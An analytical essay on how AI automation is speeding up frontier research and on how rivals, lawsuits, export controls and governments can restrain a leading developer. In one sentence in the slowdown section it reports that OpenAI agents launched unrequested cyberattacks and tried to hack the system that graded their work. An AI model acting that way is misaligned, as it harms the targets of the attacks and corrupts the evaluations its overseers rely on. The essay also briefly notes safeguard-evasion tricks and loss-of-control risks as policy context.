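METR tests public models to measure their *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

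*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. If the whole industry had doubled its pace, we would expect a doubling time closer to two months. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. It found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

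The acceleration at Anthropic might therefore be smaller than METR thinks, or mostly confined to Anthropic, or visible mainly in models that the public can't use. It could also show up less clearly in time horizons than in benchmark scores. We can't tell which from the time horizons, but they make a doubling of progress across all public models look unlikely.

Time horizons also cover only tasks whose answers are easy to check. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, and may become the bottleneck when AI does everything else quickly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

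### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had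 already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On METR's central figures, total progress has about doubled but AI accounts for only a 1.7-fold increase, so whether anyone has observed the threshold being crossed depends on how strictly they attribute the speed-up to AI. It matters more to Anthropic's rivals that Anthropic, which may already be ahead, expects its own AI to make it faster still.

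### Do rivals get the same speed-up?

OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's compute had grown a lot too.

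OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. But when its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases. OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models.

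Some outside evidence also comes from Epoch AI, which examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI. By these estimates, individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. That is hard to do without a lot of help from AI, but Codex is a software product, so its development may not resemble research on new models.

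These figures show that OpenAI has the same kind of help as Anthropic and has been using much more of it since the summer. They don't show whether its research has accelerated as much, and neither does the 1.4 in METR's table, because adding other developers' models changes the comparison but doesn't produce a separate figure for each rival.

Public scores suggest that Anthropic has recently improved faster than OpenAI. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now improving faster because it was already slightly faster before each company's pace doubled. At the rates scaling01 estimated in July, Anthropic would gain another 4 ECI points on OpenAI each year, or 11 if Mythos Preview is included. The scores are so uncertain that confirming a difference near 4 points a year could take a year or more. If OpenAI gets a similar boost from AI a few months later, the difference might disappear before anyone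 could confirm it.

The evidence is less direct for Google and the Chinese developers, though Amodei thought the acceleration was starting across the industry. Chinese developers can use good open-weight models in their research, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance in security tests shows that at least one of them was still keeping up in security in late 2026.

AI help uses compute, which Chinese developers are short of. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth each use more than $7,000. DeepSeek pays a junior researcher about $400 to $800 per working day, so at those prices it would have to spend roughly a second salary on each researcher to match OpenAI's median. Chinese models are cheaper, but they trail the best American ones. A trailing developer with few chips could therefore have access to the same kind of help and still get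 a smaller speed-up.

The 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff also comes from internal models, which rivals can't rent. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from leading companies. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

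Theft could spread the speed-up more widely. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI good enough to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

### The missing comparison

Anthropic has AECI, and OpenAI's November follow-up report, *The jagged frontier*, includes a section on an "OpenAI ECI". Finding out whether rivals get the same speed-up would require each developer to publish scores for its internal models on a common set of benchmarks, along with the date each one finished training. Scores for public models alone mix up the pace of research with decisions about when to release them.

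Developers would also have to publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and how researchers divide their time. To keep up with a company that is getting faster, a rival needs more chips if the gain comes mainly from buying chips, or a similar model if it comes from a better internal model. Companies could measure an internal model's value directly by giving some teams their newest system and others the best one a competitor could rent, then comparing how much useful research each team completes.

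Anthropic's redactions suggest it would refuse to publish much of this data. An outside evaluator could collect the same data from several companies in confidence and publish only the comparison. METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, although at OpenAI it tested how well the company monitors its AI agents.

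## What rivals and governments have done to restrain a leader

Anthropic expects its own AI to speed up its research even more, but in November 2026 it postponed training its next generation of models. Its rivals didn't force the delay, and because they were close, Anthropic had more to lose by waiting. That summer, the American government, which had no frontier model of its own, had made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks.

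### Competition from cheaper and rival models

Open-weight models hold down what the leading companies can charge for routine work, but they haven't stopped those companies from growing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that by September Anthropic was preparing to go public after two profitable quarters in a row. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 two months earlier. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper on competition with China, businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier models, and investors have begun to worry about how the developers will make money. The leaders' profits might be higher without this competition, but nobody can observe that directly.

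The leading companies put more pressure on one another, which mostly makes them hurry. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July statement by high-ranking employees of several leading companies, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

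A company can resist that pressure. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. For part of that time, OpenAI was selling a model of similar general capability. Anthropic still restricted Mythos, but the competition probably made each extra week more expensive.

### The calls to slow down

In June, Anthropic argued that a slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part. If only one slowed down, the others could overtake it and progress would continue almost as fast as before.

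On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons, neither of which involved pressure from a trailing developer. AI progress had sped up, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of progress would have to wait for an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually for one with authoritarian governments. Evaluators take little of a company's time, so Anthropic could accept them alone, but limiting its pace would set it back much more unless its rivals did the same.

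Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the proposal on the same day. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were more divided. On 29 September, the White House published an accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that its commitments are voluntary and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei credits the accord with recommending something similar to the outside evaluators. The accord seems to have adopted only the less demanding part of the September plan.

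In November, Anthropic went further by unilaterally delaying its next models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It plans to use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several people who led its capabilities work.

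After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait about a fifth as long on its own as it would if every developer had to wait. This difference is only a rough guide to how much close rivals discourage a company from slowing down, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

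Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of the cost of falling behind.

### How much of a lead a delay uses up

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The table shows how much of its lead a developer would lose if it made no progress during a delay while the follower continued as before.

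| Delay | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 23% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| 6 weeks | 69% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 to 90 days | 99% to 148% | 49% to 74% | 28% to 42% | 11% to 16% |

The first column roughly fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which have often been about two months apart, and the third fits China's recent lag. Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead over China to between 12 and 24 months, and 18 months is the midpoint of that range.

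The actual losses are probably smaller. A developer can keep doing research with its older models while it waits, and the model it trains after a six-week delay may be better than the one it would have trained without the delay. But the waiting period applies again to every new model.

A six-week delay uses up most of a two-month lead, but only about a fifth of a seven-month one. Other American companies are the main reason an American company has so much to lose by slowing down. Congress could slow all of them at once, and a short delay would still leave them ahead of China.

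A law could also change who is ahead, so its design matters a lot to whether followers remain an effective check. Karpf points out that the company calling for a slowdown is currently winning the race, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A uniform slowdown might suit the leader. If a law halved everyone's pace, a follower four months behind would need eight months to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap would stay the same, but the leader's time lead would double. If the law instead applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, the leader would have to wait and its followers wouldn't, so they would catch up a little with every new model.

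Leaders also push their followers to move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and adds that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei concedes both points. In the November essay, he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks a company's example has more influence when it leads.

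### The antitrust suit

Six days after the September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that customers get less for their money as a result. As evidence, they cite the endorsements on 12 September and the employees' statement in July.

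The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to competitors agreeing on restraint among themselves, which Huamani quotes them as calling a "shortcut".

The plaintiffs' case seems to depend on whether the companies made an agreement. Competitors can independently make the same decision, and praising a proposal in public doesn't commit anyone to carrying it out. But even an unsuccessful suit gives each company's lawyers a reason to keep the company out of detailed talks about who will slow down and by how much. Without such talks, a company can't be confident that its rivals will slow down too.

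Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least to make them possible through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one.

An exemption from antitrust law would be risky. Companies that can meet to agree on the pace of research could also agree on prices, or on terms that make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Antitrust law usually protects followers, for example by stopping a leader from buying them. If the few companies at the frontier became partners, they would be less likely to check one another.

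The suit therefore pushes companies towards the two options the plaintiffs accept. A company can slow down alone, which puts it at a disadvantage when rivals are close, or it can ask for a law that covers everyone, which may take years.

### The order of 12 June

The government acted much faster when it used powers it already had. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and disabled both for all customers three days later. An export control directive had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign. The law firm calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.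 Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

The government could do this without a model anywhere near as good as Fable 5. It had legal authority over Anthropic, which has its offices, staff and many of its customers in the United States, and Anthropic complied. A rival could also sabotage a leader without an equally good model, but a legal order is far easier and carries no risk of war.

The order restrained the leading company's sales much more than its research. Anthropic could keep working on its next models, although losing access to the newest existing ones might have affected any foreign staff who relied on them. If a leader mainly wants to use its best AI to build better AI, stopping it from selling a model could even free some of its chips for research.

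The order also helped to protect the American lead over China, because it restricted foreign access and took Fable 5 away from anyone who might have wanted to distil it. Because of the withdrawal, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If the White House was accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Moonshot had less time to copy it than the release dates suggest.

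OpenAI also initially restricted access to GPT-5.6 that year at the government's request. This makes it less likely that the government had simply singled out Anthropic. A government request can have much the same effect as an order if the company feels unable to refuse it.

### A voluntary framework with force behind it

An executive order earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licences, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October, the administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share those models with foreign governments.

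Critics disagree about what is wrong with the executive order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order is the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to avoid normal rulemaking and accountability. Both could be right, since a company may face no consequences for refusing to cooperate until the government decides to use another power against it, and cooperating doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

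That June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more predictable check, modelled on aircraft regulation. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. The government could block a model's deployment only because of those risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

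Pre-release testing may also come too late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If the framework had applied and Anthropic had given the full 30 days' notice, the government would have received access 12 days after the staff did. That isn't long now, but if AI research became ten times as fast, 12 days would bring as much progress as four months do today. If a company kept a model for its own research and never released it, a rule that counts back from the release date would never apply.

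A government can restrain a leading company without having equally good AI, but it needs to know what the company is doing and be willing to intervene. A company with much better AI than anyone else might find it easier to hide its work or persuade officials to leave it alone. The government might come to rely on the company's models for its own security. None of this happened in June 2026, when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals by months at most, so the episode is weak evidence about what a government could do to a company with a much larger lead.

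### Export controls and China's chip programme

The US government has done far more to hold back China, the main country trailing it in AI, than to hold back its own companies. Over three administrations, it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but has had trouble replacing what it can't buy.

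Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese developers can still build good models despite the shortage, as Meituan showed when it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

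The controls have not fully worked. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The current rules allow this because they cover chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic's paper appeared in May.

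Skeptics of the controls argue that they encourage China to build its own chip industry and find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls. That shows the controls didn't start the programmes, but they may still have sped them up. Anthropic also argues that efficient methods can't replace compute, because developers need compute to discover them and benefit more from them when they have more chips. This reply is stronger, and it fits the evidence that Chinese developers have made up for only part of their shortage of compute.

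Export controls weaken most of the ways China could check an American leader. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can serve fewer customers, run less AI for cyber defence and do less AI research. The controls don't affect China's nuclear weapons and leave its factories largely intact. So if the controls succeed, China will have to rely more on threats and less on competing, which may make the balance more dangerous.

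### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper explicitly calls for widening the gap with China. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls, stopping distillation and spreading American AI around the world.

The paper cites a study estimating that stronger controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and both countries have equally good software, an elevenfold advantage equals a lead of about 12 and a half months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require a hundredfold advantage, or a growing lead in software as well. Anthropic expects the software lead to compound, and it wants the United States to have that lead. It argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments and discover better algorithms,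 and that this effect will get stronger as AI does more of the research.

Anthropic gives several reasons why a longer American lead would be safer. If Chinese companies are only slightly behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers have also been less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A longer lead would also give democracies time to set rules for each new generation of AI before China had anything similar, and let the United States negotiate from a stronger position.

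What Anthropic did next gives this some support. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the November plan partly by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. A leader that feels safe may be more willing to slow down. But if Amodei is right, the existing lead of perhaps seven months already seems long enough for the precautions he wants, so it's unclear why the country would need two years.

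A longer lead over China also wouldn't relieve the pressure that American companies put on one another. In the paper's favourable scenario, a few American developers share the frontier in 2028. They could still be two months apart, and a six-week delay would hurt each one's competitive position as much as it does now. The paper doesn't say how much of the 12-to-24-month lead anyone would use for safety. The lead is still growing in the scenario, so the leaders evidently haven't used it to slow down.

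### The case against a longer lead

The main objection is that a lead long enough to make the leader feel safe may also make the leader impossible to resist. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be worth 14 to 28 points, compared with a gap of 5 to 8 points for most of 2026. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would equal 10 to 20 years of progress at today's pace. No follower could expect to defend itself with its own AI against a leader that far ahead. Even if the leader never attacked anyone, its good behaviour would depend entirely on its own laws and politics.

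Anthropic trusts democracies with such a lead more than it trusts the Chinese Communist Party, and many people would agree. But its essays suggest that this trust needs safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could let dangerous actors seize power suddenly, and that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. A foreign rival close behind the leader can't prevent a coup in Washington, but it can limit what those who seized power could do to the rest of the world.

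China might act before the American lead grows, perhaps by sabotaging American data centres. *2028* describes an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but the prospect of one might instead provoke China. The paper includes a warning sign of this from a Chinese cybersecurity analyst, who wrote after Mythos Preview was announced that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

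Negotiations so far don't clearly support Anthropic's view that safety talks go best when the American lead is large. In September 2026, two months after Kimi K3 had sharply cut that lead and left China close behind, the White House took steps during a state visit to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a small measure that doesn't limit what either country can build, and the timing may be a coincidence.
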